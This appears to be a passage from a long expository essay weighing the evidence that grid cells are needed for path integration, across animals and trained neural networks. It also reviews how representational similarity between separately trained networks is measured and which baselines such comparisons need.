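An animal that knows which way it is facing still has to work out where it is. In 2005 a Norwegian group led by Edvard and May-Britt Moser described cells in the rat's brain, called grid cells, that seem to help with this. Each grid cell fires at many spots across the floor of an enclosure. The spots form a lattice of equilateral triangles, so each spot's nearest neighbours form a hexagon. The nearby hippocampus contains place cells, which typically fire at a single spot. The claim to test is that any animal that tracks its position by path integration needs grid cells.

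Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, list four features that a full explanation would have to cover:

- Each cell's firing spots form a hexagonal lattice.
- Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing and orientation, and differ only by a shift.
- A rat has a handful of modules, each with a different lattice.
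- Each module has partner cells that fire on the same lattice, but only when the rat faces a particular direction.

An animal or a model can have the first feature without the others, so "it has grid cells" is too loose a description for the test.

### Rats, bats and people

Bats crawling on a flat surface have the same triangular grids as rats and mice, according to *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells*. The evidence from people is mostly indirect, because brain scanners cannot pick out single cells. But if a person's grid cells share an orientation, the scanner signal should vary with the direction of travel and repeat every 60°. *Grid-cell representations in mental simulation* describes a search for this sixfold pattern in people who only imagined facing in different directions. In 2013 Joshua Jacobs and his colleagues reported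 grid-like firing in individual human neurons, using electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy.

These species probably count as one case, because they all inherited an entorhinal cortex, the region next to the hippocampus where most grid cells lie, and nobody has evidence that grids arose in it more than once. *The self-organization of grid cells in 3D* likewise treats the similarity between rodents and bats as a sign of shared neural machinery. A second case would have to come from outside the mammals.

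### Birds and fish

Birds have a hippocampus but no layered cortex. Applegate, Gutnichenko and colleagues (2023), in *An entorhinal-like region in food-caching birds*, traced the connections of the hippocampus in chickadees, which hide large numbers of seeds and remember where they are. The largest input came from a neighbouring region with much the same position and connections as the entorhinal cortex. The researchers then recorded from this region in four tufted titmice, close relatives of chickadees, as the birds looked for seeds in an arena about as large as those in which rats show grids.

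In the part of the region where grids seemed most likely, 405 of the 1,270 recorded cells responded to the bird's position, and 64% of those fired at more than one spot. Some also had more evenly spaced spots than chance would produce. But none passed the standard test for a grid, which rotates a cell's map of firing against itself. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. By the 3/N rule, zero out of 405 means that grid cells probably make up less than about 0.7% of such cells in these birds. (The true limit is somewhat higher, because some cells were probably counted on more than one day.)

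Applegate and colleagues offer three explanations for the resemblance between the two regions, and more than one may be true. Birds and mammals may have inherited the region from a common ancestor, they may have evolved it separately, or such firing may arise naturally in any network that has to navigate. All three explanations concern cells with several firing spots, whereas the hexagonal lattice is still known only from mammals. Recordings from quails found head-direction cells but generally no place or grid cells. *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* (Hough, 2022) includes a category of "pattern, grid, and boundary cells", but the label alone is not evidence of a hexagonal lattice.

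Fish have place cells too. Yang, Mammen and colleagues (2024), in *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon*, imaged almost the whole brain of freely swimming larvae and found about 1,080 place cells per fish, most of them in the forebrain. The cells mostly kept their firing spots when the experimenters dimmed the lights or hid the landmarks. When the experimenters rotated the walls 180° without turning the fish, the cells' map stayed closer to its old position than to the rotated one. This suggests that the fish updates its position partly from its own movements. Goldfish have cells that respond to edges, heading and swimming movements, and others that encode the distance and direction of a boundary. Nobody seems to have reported a hexagonal lattice in a fish.

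The titmice and zebrafish are evidence against the idea that navigation usually produces grids. They are weaker evidence against the idea that tracking position requires grids, because nobody has shown how accurately either animal can track its position without landmarks, or whether it uses these cells to do so.

### Why hexagons, and why several spacings

A grid cell fires in the same way at every spot on its lattice, so its firing leaves the animal's position ambiguous. The farther apart two spots are, the less likely the animal is to confuse them. With one spot per square metre, nearest neighbours are 1 m apart on a square lattice and 1.07 m apart on a hexagonal one. More detailed calculations, which measure how precisely a noisy population of cells can encode position, also favour the hexagonal lattice over all others. A 7% advantage in spacing is a reason to prefer hexagons, but it hardly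 shows that no other lattice would work.

Combining modules removes most of the ambiguity. Suppose an animal moves along a line and needs to know its position to the nearest metre. Three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 m need 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells, and their combined activity repeats only after 60 m. It would take 60 place cells, each firing in one spot, to cover the same distance.

The brain could also read the modules like the digits of a number, with the widest lattice giving a rough position and each narrower one refining it. In 2015 Xue-Xin Wei, Jason Prentice and Vijay Balasubramanian used this idea to predict the ratio r between successive spacings. In two dimensions, each module needs a number of cells proportional to r² to narrow the position down enough for the next. The number of modules needed to cover a fixed range of scales is proportional to 1/ln r. The total is therefore

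number of cells ∝ r² / ln r

which is smallest when r = √e, or about 1.65. For more realistic neurons, they predicted a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7. Early measurements in rodents also gave 1.4 to 1.7.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because some of the measurements, from 2007, came before the prediction. A ratio of 1.4 also requires only 7% more cells than the best ratio, and a ratio of 2 only 6% more, so saving cells gives little reason to expect 1.65 in particular. Dorrell and Whittington add that recording several modules at once is difficult, so the ratio may not even be constant. Khona, Chandra and Fiete's model of how the modules develop predicts unequal ratios and also fits the measurements well. Developmental bias could therefore explain the spacings without selection for an ideal ratio.

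### Why path integration matters

Grid cells are not the most efficient code for position alone. Cells in the same module fail to distinguish exactly the same pairs of places, so combining their activity doesn't help tell those places apart. The cells would usually convey more information if each one's lattice were turned to a different angle or its firing spots were scattered.

The shared lattice helps the brain update the position after a step. If a rat moves 10 cm north, activity in each module has to pass to the cells whose lattices lie 10 cm farther north, and the same connections can do this wherever the rat is. If the firing spots were irregular, the brain would have to learn the right change for each combination of active cells. The usual model of a module is a two-dimensional version of the ring attractor. Because a lattice repeats in two directions, the module's activity states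 form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The partner cells push the activity across this surface as the animal moves, and estimates of the connections between the two kinds of cell match the model.

Experiments on mice support the idea that grid cells help track position. When researchers removed one type of glutamate receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex, the grid cells lost their normal firing pattern but other spatial cells kept theirs, and the mice became worse at path integration.

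Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code under different requirements. They limited the number of neurons and did not allow negative firing rates.

| How the brain reads position | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| By adding up weighted activity | Place cells | One grid module |
| By recognising combinations of active cells | Cells with several irregular spots | Several grid modules |

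The titmouse cells look like the irregular code in the table, so this part of the bird's brain may store positions without updating them. Researchers could test this guess by disrupting the region and seeing whether the birds still path-integrate.

The table applies only when neurons are scarce. If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in every case, even with path integration. In Dorrell and Whittington's calculations, grids are therefore the best solution to path integration only when a brain has too few neurons to give each position its own.

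### Flying bats and climbing rats

Three-dimensional space provided a stricter test of the packing argument, because theorists made their predictions before anyone had the recordings. If grids are the best way to pack firing spots, then the spots of an animal that moves through a volume should be stacked like oranges. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* names the two regular lattices that stack this way. Spheres fill about 74% of the space in both, compared with 52% in a simple cubic arrangement.

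Two studies in 2021 found neither lattice, one recording from bats flying round a room and the other from rats climbing through a maze made of a three-dimensional grid of bars. In the bats, according to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, neighbouring spots were similar distances apart but did not lie at regular angles. In the rats, the arrangement was consistent with chance. A climbing rat can only follow the bars, so it may not face the task that the theory describes, but this would not explain the result in bats.

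More recent recordings suggest that bats may have kept the flat grid. Qi and Yartsev (2026) found in *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* that individual flight paths, both in the wild and in the laboratory, lie along two-dimensional planes. Within the plane of a flight, a hexagonal lattice described the firing of single cells well, and the activity of cells in the same module was consistent with a torus. If the plane of the lattice changes between flights, combining the flights into one three-dimensional map could make the lattice look irregular. That might explain the 2021 result, though the two studies may also have recorded different kinds of flight.

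The predicted three-dimensional lattice is missing in either case. *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, a theoretical paper from 2015, assumed that an animal needs equal precision in every direction, but allowed that the brain might instead combine flat maps. Qi and Yartsev's result fits that alternative, but it also fits the simpler idea that bats inherited a two-dimensional circuit from mammals that lived on surfaces and adapted its use to flight.

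### How insects find their way home without a grid

A desert ant can wander more than 100 m from its nest in search of food and then run almost straight back. Insects have no entorhinal cortex, and nobody has found grid cells in them. They probably do path integration in the central complex, which also contains the fly's ring of heading neurons.

Neurons in the central complex can represent a vector, meaning a distance and a direction, as a wave of activity. The position of the wave's peak gives the direction and its height gives the distance. Suppose each neuron i has a preferred direction θᵢ. A step of length d in direction φ adds d cos(θᵢ − φ) to that neuron's activity. The total after many steps is

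mᵢ = Σ d cos(θᵢ − φ) = L cos(θᵢ − Φ)

where L is the insect's distance from the nest and Φ is its direction from the nest. The total always has this form because the sum of cosine waves with the same period is another cosine wave.

For example, take four neurons that prefer east, north, west and south. Walking 3 m east adds 3, 0, −3 and 0 to their activity, and walking 4 m north adds 0, 4, 0 and −4. The totals are 3, 4, −3 and −4. They lie on a wave of height 5 that peaks 53° north of east, so the nest is 5 m away in the opposite direction. (Firing rates cannot be negative, so real neurons would have to add a constant.)

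Insects have much of the necessary machinery. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* uses a map of the fly's neural connections to describe neurons that seem to reshape the heading bump into a cosine-like wave, which makes vectors easy to add. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* notes that neurons farther along the pathway also encode velocity as waves. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* explains that insects can estimate how far they have travelled from the movement of the scene across their eyes. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes neurons that can reverse a vector, which would turn the outward direction into the homeward one. The steering circuit can then compare the insect's heading with its goal. The memory that holds the running total is the least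 certain part, and researchers know it mostly from models.

The vector code shows that path integration does not require grid cells. This would be true even if insects turned out to store the total in another way, because the calculation works without a lattice.

Someone who thinks tracking position requires grid cells could reply that an ant's task is easier than a rat's. The ant mainly needs the way back to one place, while a rat's grid cells may support a map of many. A single wave also has limited precision. If its height can take 100 distinguishable levels and has to cover 100 m, the insect knows its distance only to the nearest metre. Three grid modules that each distinguish ten positions could in principle separate 1,000 positions along the same line. The claim would then be that an animal needs grids to track its position precisely over a large area with few neurons. The ant doesn't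 contradict this claim, but the claim is much narrower than the original, and the theory behind it comes mostly from comparing codes that modellers thought to include.

### The first grids in trained networks

In 2018 two groups reported that recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network at the next moment, developed grid-like units by themselves when trained to track their position. This looked like independent evidence that the task forces the structure.

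Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), gave their networks movement signals and had them report x and y coordinates. Some units fired in lattice patterns, though these were often square, and others fired in parallel bands. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a larger system that also learned to reach goals. Its grid-like units appeared in a layer where the training program randomly silenced units. Later critics argued that these grid-like units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

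Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, then reported grid-like responses in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as evidence that the grid is an effective code. It is at least as good a reason to suspect that the criteria for a grid were too loose, or that something other than the task produced the pattern.

### A wavelength hidden in the output

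Ben Sorscher and his colleagues obtained much better hexagonal grids from 2019 onwards. They trained networks to predict the activity of artificial place cells instead of coordinates. Each artificial cell fired most at one location and was suppressed in a ring around it, a response shaped like a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wider one).

That choice has a large effect, because any map of firing can be broken down into waves of different lengths. For a plain bell curve, the longest waves are the strongest. For a narrow curve of width σ minus one twice as wide with the same total, the strength of each wave is proportional to

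exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. This is zero for the very longest waves and greatest at a wavelength of about 6.5σ. If σ is 10 cm, the strongest wavelength is 65 cm. Three such waves crossing at 60° add up to a hexagonal lattice with spots about 75 cm apart. Two crossing at right angles would give a square lattice, but a ban on negative firing favours the hexagonal one. The person who picks σ therefore largely picks the grid's spacing before training begins.

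In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks with different designs and outputs. Many learned to track position without developing grids, and the grids that did form depended on particular output codes, such as the difference of Gaussians. More realistic place cells generally did not produce grids. The researchers concluded that the earlier results came more from the modellers' choices than from the task.

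Sorscher's group replied that their theory already explained when grids should and should not appear, so failures under other conditions did not refute it. Schaeffer's side then published two more responses. Dorrell and Whittington think the need for special settings is "clearly not fatal", since the brain might use those settings, but they see the unrealistic place cells as a serious problem. Their judgment is fair if the question is whether brains could make grids this way. But the need for special settings is a bigger problem for the claim that the task forces grids. If networks can do the task under many settings but make grids only under a few, the settings explain the grids better than the task does.

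The theory also clarified that path integration aligns the cells' lattices, although the output code alone can make them hexagonal. Training on the same output without path integration produces hexagonal cells whose lattices fall into two groups, rotated 30° from each other. Adding path integration aligns the two groups into a proper module. This works with several training goals and methods, and *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) supports it with a different learning rule.

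### Newer networks

Later models rely less on the disputed place cells. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives grids mathematically by requiring the code to distinguish positions, allow path integration and use limited, non-negative activity. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and others trained networks that developed several aligned modules without any place-cell output. But their training included separate goals for keeping different positions apart, matching changes in activity to distances moved, and limiting the network's capacity. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) obtains hexagonal patterns with another training goal.

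*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network with a more natural task, which is to predict its next sensory input from distorted observations and signals about its own movement. Each unit either only excites or only inhibits other units, as most neurons do. Grid and place cells can emerge together in this network, although place cells dominate under some conditions. This is better evidence than the early networks provided, because the training did not specify what a place cell should look like.

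Dorrell and Whittington, who have their own model in this field, argue that most of the literature now agrees that networks reliably learn grids if they have to path-integrate, encode position well and obey biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. They admit that nobody has established exactly which limits are necessary. The agreement is also partly due to selection, since modellers knew what a grid looked like and kept adjusting their networks until one appeared.

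Several standard recurrent networks that develop grid cells can track their position without them, because the units that fire in parallel bands do the path integration. According to a 2025 analysis by Tianhao Chu and colleagues, the network splits movement across a plane into movement along two lines and tracks each with a ring attractor. The grid cells then form from the band-like units, because the training goal rewards a lattice.

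Brains seem to work differently, since the measured connections suggest that grid cells and their direction-sensitive partners update position together. Dorrell and Whittington know of no report of this mechanism in a trained network, and of no model of this kind that reproduces all four features of the grid code.

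## Measuring similarity between separately trained networks

Modellers know which pattern to look for in networks trained to track position, but nobody knows in advance what activity should look like in networks that learn to recognise pictures or predict text. The neurons in two such networks also don't correspond. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two networks that learned from the same pictures. One might represent a Persian cat with 512 numbers that begin 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other with 2,048 numbers that begin −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Comparing these lists number by number would be pointless, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

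Researchers instead compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. Suppose network A represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a truck as (0, 1), while network B uses (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The similarity of two inputs within a network can be measured by their dot product, which is found by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. Both networks give 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck, because B's representation is A's rotated by a right angle. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this approach as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

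### CKA, neighbour overlap and stitching

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. Let X be a table of network A's activity, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let Y be the same for network B. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in a table. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one network varies with a unit in the other. The same number comes from

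CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of inputs i and j in network A, and Lᵢⱼ is their dot product in network B. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Reordering a network's units, rotating its activity or multiplying all of it by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching the activity in one direction changes it. For example, if a network has two equally active, uncorrelated units and a copy of it triples the activity of one of them, their CKA is only 0.78, although both networks carry the same information.

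Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close together. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and calculates the share that appear in both:

overlap = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The final score is the average over all inputs. It doesn't depend on the exact distances, the order of the neighbours or the arrangement of anything farther away.

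Among 1,024 inputs, each input has 1,023 possible neighbours. If networks A and B are unrelated and k is 10, each of an input's ten neighbours in A has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among its ten in B. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about 1%.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activity. An input passes through the first few layers of network A, then a new layer, then the remaining layers of network B. Researchers train only the new layer, which can apply a linear transformation and a constant shift. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible at that point. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study that successfully joined a network trained on one large set of pictures to one trained on pictures of places. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

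Maiorca and others later joined networks without training a new layer. They described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, which gave both networks shared coordinates.

| Measure | Differences that do not affect the score | Score for unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Order of units, rotation, overall scale | Depends on the numbers of units and inputs |
| Neighbour overlap | The same, plus exact distances and the arrangement of distant inputs | k/(n − 1) for n inputs |
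| Stitching | Anything the new layer can undo, and information that the second network does not use | Depends on the task |

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Huh and colleagues, started the present debate. It proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only from shadows on the wall. In this view, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either gradually come to represent that world.

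Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best representation for this task gives observations a and b a dot product of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 2% of the time, that is twice as often as chance would produce, and the logarithm is 0.69. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so networks trained on either should arrive at the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data break this condition. A belief in free speech, for instance, is easy to write down but hard to photograph.

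Huh and colleagues expected larger and more general networks to have more similar representations. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a single task (the contravariance principle), and a larger network is more likely to find the best of them. They added that networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another. To compare vision with language, it used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, giving the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each pair of networks, it measured how much a picture's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its caption, and kept the highest score across all pairs of layers. The better a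 language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear.

The overlap reached only about 0.16, meaning that two networks shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference. They had chosen neighbour overlap after CKA showed a very weak trend, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible, and they reported the choice openly, but a measure chosen partly because it showed a trend needs testing on other data and against other measures.

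Opinions of the evidence differ widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming", while Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. Phillip Isola, the senior author, said he finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases without it. Giving more weight to convergent cases is a reasonable way to search for a general law, but it can introduce ascertainment bias into estimates of how similar networks are, the same bias that affects catalogues of convergent animals.

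### Shuffling the captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, supplied a null model. They shuffled one network's inputs so that pictures and captions no longer matched, recalculated the score and repeated this many times. Any similarity that remains after shuffling comes from the method. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

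(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the real score is below τ.

Calibration hardly changes neighbour overlap, whose chance level is low and doesn't depend on network size. CKA's chance level, however, rises with the number of units. If two networks have d units each and their activity is pure noise, their expected CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.33 for networks of 512 units and 0.80 for networks of 4,096. Units in real networks are correlated, which lowers the figure. Since larger networks are usually more capable, this effect alone could make similarity appear to rise with capability.

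Keeping only the score of the best pair of layers inflates the result further, especially for deeper networks, which have more pairs to choose from. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by also taking the best pair in every shuffle and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled ones.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. But a version of CKA that emphasises the distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. They called this the Aristotelian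 Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

With a correlation of 0.45, some trend in CKA may remain. Shuffling is also a lenient test, because it only rules out that the two networks have nothing in common.

### How fine is the agreement?

Two networks can score well above chance even if they agree only on broad categories. Suppose both networks sort the 1,024 inputs into the same 16 categories of 64, but each input's 10 nearest neighbours in each network are drawn independently at random from the other 63 inputs in its category. The expected overlap is then 10/63, or 0.16, which is as high as the score that Huh and colleagues reported.

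Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how detailed the agreement is by adding more inputs. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other car. Among millions of inputs, the nearest neighbour in a vision network can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it can be a caption about the same model of car. For the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million.

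A stricter test would lower any score, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of all inputs, so that it grew with the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable, as it would in the example with 16 categories. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million inputs is still far above chance, so the agreement must be somewhat finer than in that example. But most of the matching nearest neighbours they looked at in the larger collections were near-duplicates they had failed to remove.

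The trend with model quality also depends on how finely similarity is measured. Among a million inputs, better language models matched DINOv2 more closely on the nearest 1% of neighbours, but not on the ten nearest. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured quality with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models departed from the older models' trend, and their similarity to DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to simple text prediction.

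Wikipedia captions leave out much of what is in a picture, but the gap remained when Koepke and colleagues used longer captions. Similarity stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. By CKA, a vision network and a language network were then 83–92% as similar as two vision networks. By a measure that compares how the networks rank the distances between all pairs of inputs, they were only 51–58% as similar. Whether the networks count as similar therefore depends on the level of description, as it did for antifreeze proteins.

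Measured similarity also depends on the choice of inputs. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked the Wikipedia pictures by how closely four vision networks agreed about them. Similarity between vision networks and language models was up to twice as high for the pictures with the most agreement as for the others. This supports convergence, because a ranking made without language models predicted how well they would match the vision networks. It also means a researcher could double a similarity score by selecting the pictures.

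### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling cannot show whether training made networks similar, since networks of similar design may be alike before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 trained language models with randomly initialised versions of the same models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense.

| | CKA | Overlap of five nearest neighbours |
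|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their design, and that training drives them apart.

The CKA scores are hard to interpret by themselves. Usama and Chang did not subtract the chance level, which may be high with only 800 inputs and thousands of units. Their scores for trained models also range from zero in the first layer, which turns words into numbers, to 0.94 in the middle layers. But chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, because the chance level there is 5/799, or 0.6%, so untrained models really can be alike. Random weights don't completely scramble the input, so texts that share many words probably still produce similar activity.

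Training may have produced some convergence even though the scores are lower afterwards, by replacing a simple structure that all the models shared with a richer one that they share only in part. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports results consistent with this in vision networks. Untrained networks of the same design shared 83% of their neighbours on average, even with different random weights, but trained and untrained networks shared only 19%. Most of a trained network's structure is therefore new, so simply subtracting the untrained score from the trained one doesn't measure how much similarity was learned.

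For encoders that learn without labels, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports the opposite of Usama and Chang's result. Trained encoders were 30 to 100 times more similar to each other than untrained ones were. Baselines can evidently vary widely with the networks and inputs, so each comparison needs its own baseline.

One way to distinguish similarity that networks learn from similarity that comes from their design is to compare the networks with something external, such as brain activity or human judgments. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), untrained versions of 79 designs were far more similar to one another than chance would produce. But they were much worse than trained networks at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.36), and barely better than guessing at predicting which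 objects people judge to be similar.

Even an untrained baseline can mislead. An untrained network had seemed to match part of the human visual cortex better than a trained one did, and *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces this result to not subtracting each unit's average activity. Without that step, the comparison mostly reflects how strongly each picture activates the network overall. CKA avoids this problem because it subtracts the averages by definition.

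Similarity doesn't always accompany success either. If networks become alike because they model reality well, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.897 on problems that few models solved and 0.830 on those that most solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the harder problems. Mathematics was an exception. There, similarity was higher on the easier problems, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a calculation right.

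### Baselines for a sound comparison

These studies suggest five checks, each of which excludes a different explanation for a high score.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | The measure gives unrelated networks a high score | CKA rises when the researcher uses fewer inputs |
| The best pair of layers in each shuffle | More layers offer more chances of a match | Deeper networks look more alike even on random data |
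| Untrained networks of the same designs | The designs alone make the networks similar | The score is just as high before training |
| Networks of matched size | Width or depth affects the score | The trend with ability disappears among networks of one size |
| Pairs trained on the same kind of data | The highest realistic score is unknown | Nobody can tell whether 0.16 is high or low |

An untrained network is a control, like the cow in the comparison of bats and dolphins. It lacks the supposed cause of the similarity, but its similarity is calculated in the same way. Researchers can control for size by comparing networks that have the same numbers of units and layers but differ in ability for another reason, such as training time. Calibration is a partial substitute because it removes the effect of size on the chance level, but not any other effects size may have.

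### Translating between networks without a dictionary

The strongest evidence for convergence among text networks comes from translating between their representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained a program called vec2vec to translate one model's lists into another's. Each model processed a different million texts, so the training data never included both models' lists for the same text.

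The training rewarded translations that a second program could not tell from the target model's real lists, that came close to the original lists when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between texts. When Jha and colleagues stopped rewarding the last of these properties for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues tested the finished program on batches of 8,192 new texts. A translation counted as correct if the closest of the target model's 8,192 lists belonged to the same text. For models built on different underlying networks, between 82% and 100% of translations were correct. Guessing would be correct once in 8,192 times, and untranslated lists did no better. The program could use little besides the arrangement of the texts in each model, so the two arrangements must have been very similar.

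The result has limits. Three of the models were built on the same network, BERT, and their lists matched almost perfectly without translation. Pairs of these models are much weaker evidence for convergence because they share a starting design. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, was correct between 0% and 72% of the time. On medical records, which were very different from the training texts, translation between models with different underlying networks was correct between 1% and 60% of the time.

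The training was also unreliable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence that two models differ. The successes are stronger evidence of similarity, because picking the best of a few attempts cannot raise accuracy from one in 8,192 to 82%. They show that text-embedding models can arrange the same texts in very similar ways, but either the task or overlapping training data could have caused the similarity.

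## Are separately trained networks independent cases?

Networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor, but they may share almost everything else. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all learned partly from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and books. A match between such models could result from their shared training, just as Gouldian repetition results from inherited machinery.

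Most of the shared causes that worry biologists have a rough counterpart in networks.

| In animals | In networks | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited genes and cell types | Weights copied from an earlier network | Start from new random weights |
| Inherited ways of developing | Architecture (the wiring plan) and optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights) | Use a different architecture or optimiser |
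| A gene that passes between species | Methods that developers copy from one another | Use designs from teams that have not seen each other's work |
| A shared habitat | Shared training data | Train on data from a different source |

Training data are the hardest to classify because they help define the task, as a habitat does, but any particular dataset is also a historical accident. Networks that learn from the same collection of web pages may share its quirks, which would make them less independent. To test a claim about recognising objects in general, researchers have to train networks on different sets of pictures.

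Researchers who work with networks can change any row of the table and start again.

### A hundred networks that count as two

Suppose 100 networks all develop the same feature. If each network's result has variance σ², and the results of any two networks have correlation ρ, then the average of n results has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent networks that would be equally informative:

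m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 networks count as only about two independent ones (m = 100/50.5). By the earlier formula for an unbroken run of successes, 100 independent networks would rule out failure rates above 3%, but two would rule out only rates above 78%. Training more networks of the same kind hardly helps, because m can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Using different kinds of networks helps much more: ten unrelated families of ten networks, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family and none between families, count as about 18 independent networks.

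ρ measures how much one network's result predicts another's through causes other than the task. This differs from the similarity between their representations, since two independent networks could have nearly identical representations because the task requires them. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single family in which every network has the feature, because either a shared design or a demanding task would produce that pattern.

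### Changing one cause at a time

To test the effect of shared data, Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, task and amount of data, and varied how many training examples each pair shared, from none to all. In image classifiers and small language models, the similarity of the two networks' representations, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap. Even pairs with no examples in common were not fully independent, because both datasets came from the same source.

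One experiment varied only the task by training pairs of networks on the same pictures, each of which contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest level of overlap between the tasks, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the highest, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. CKA between the networks rose with the overlap in their tasks.

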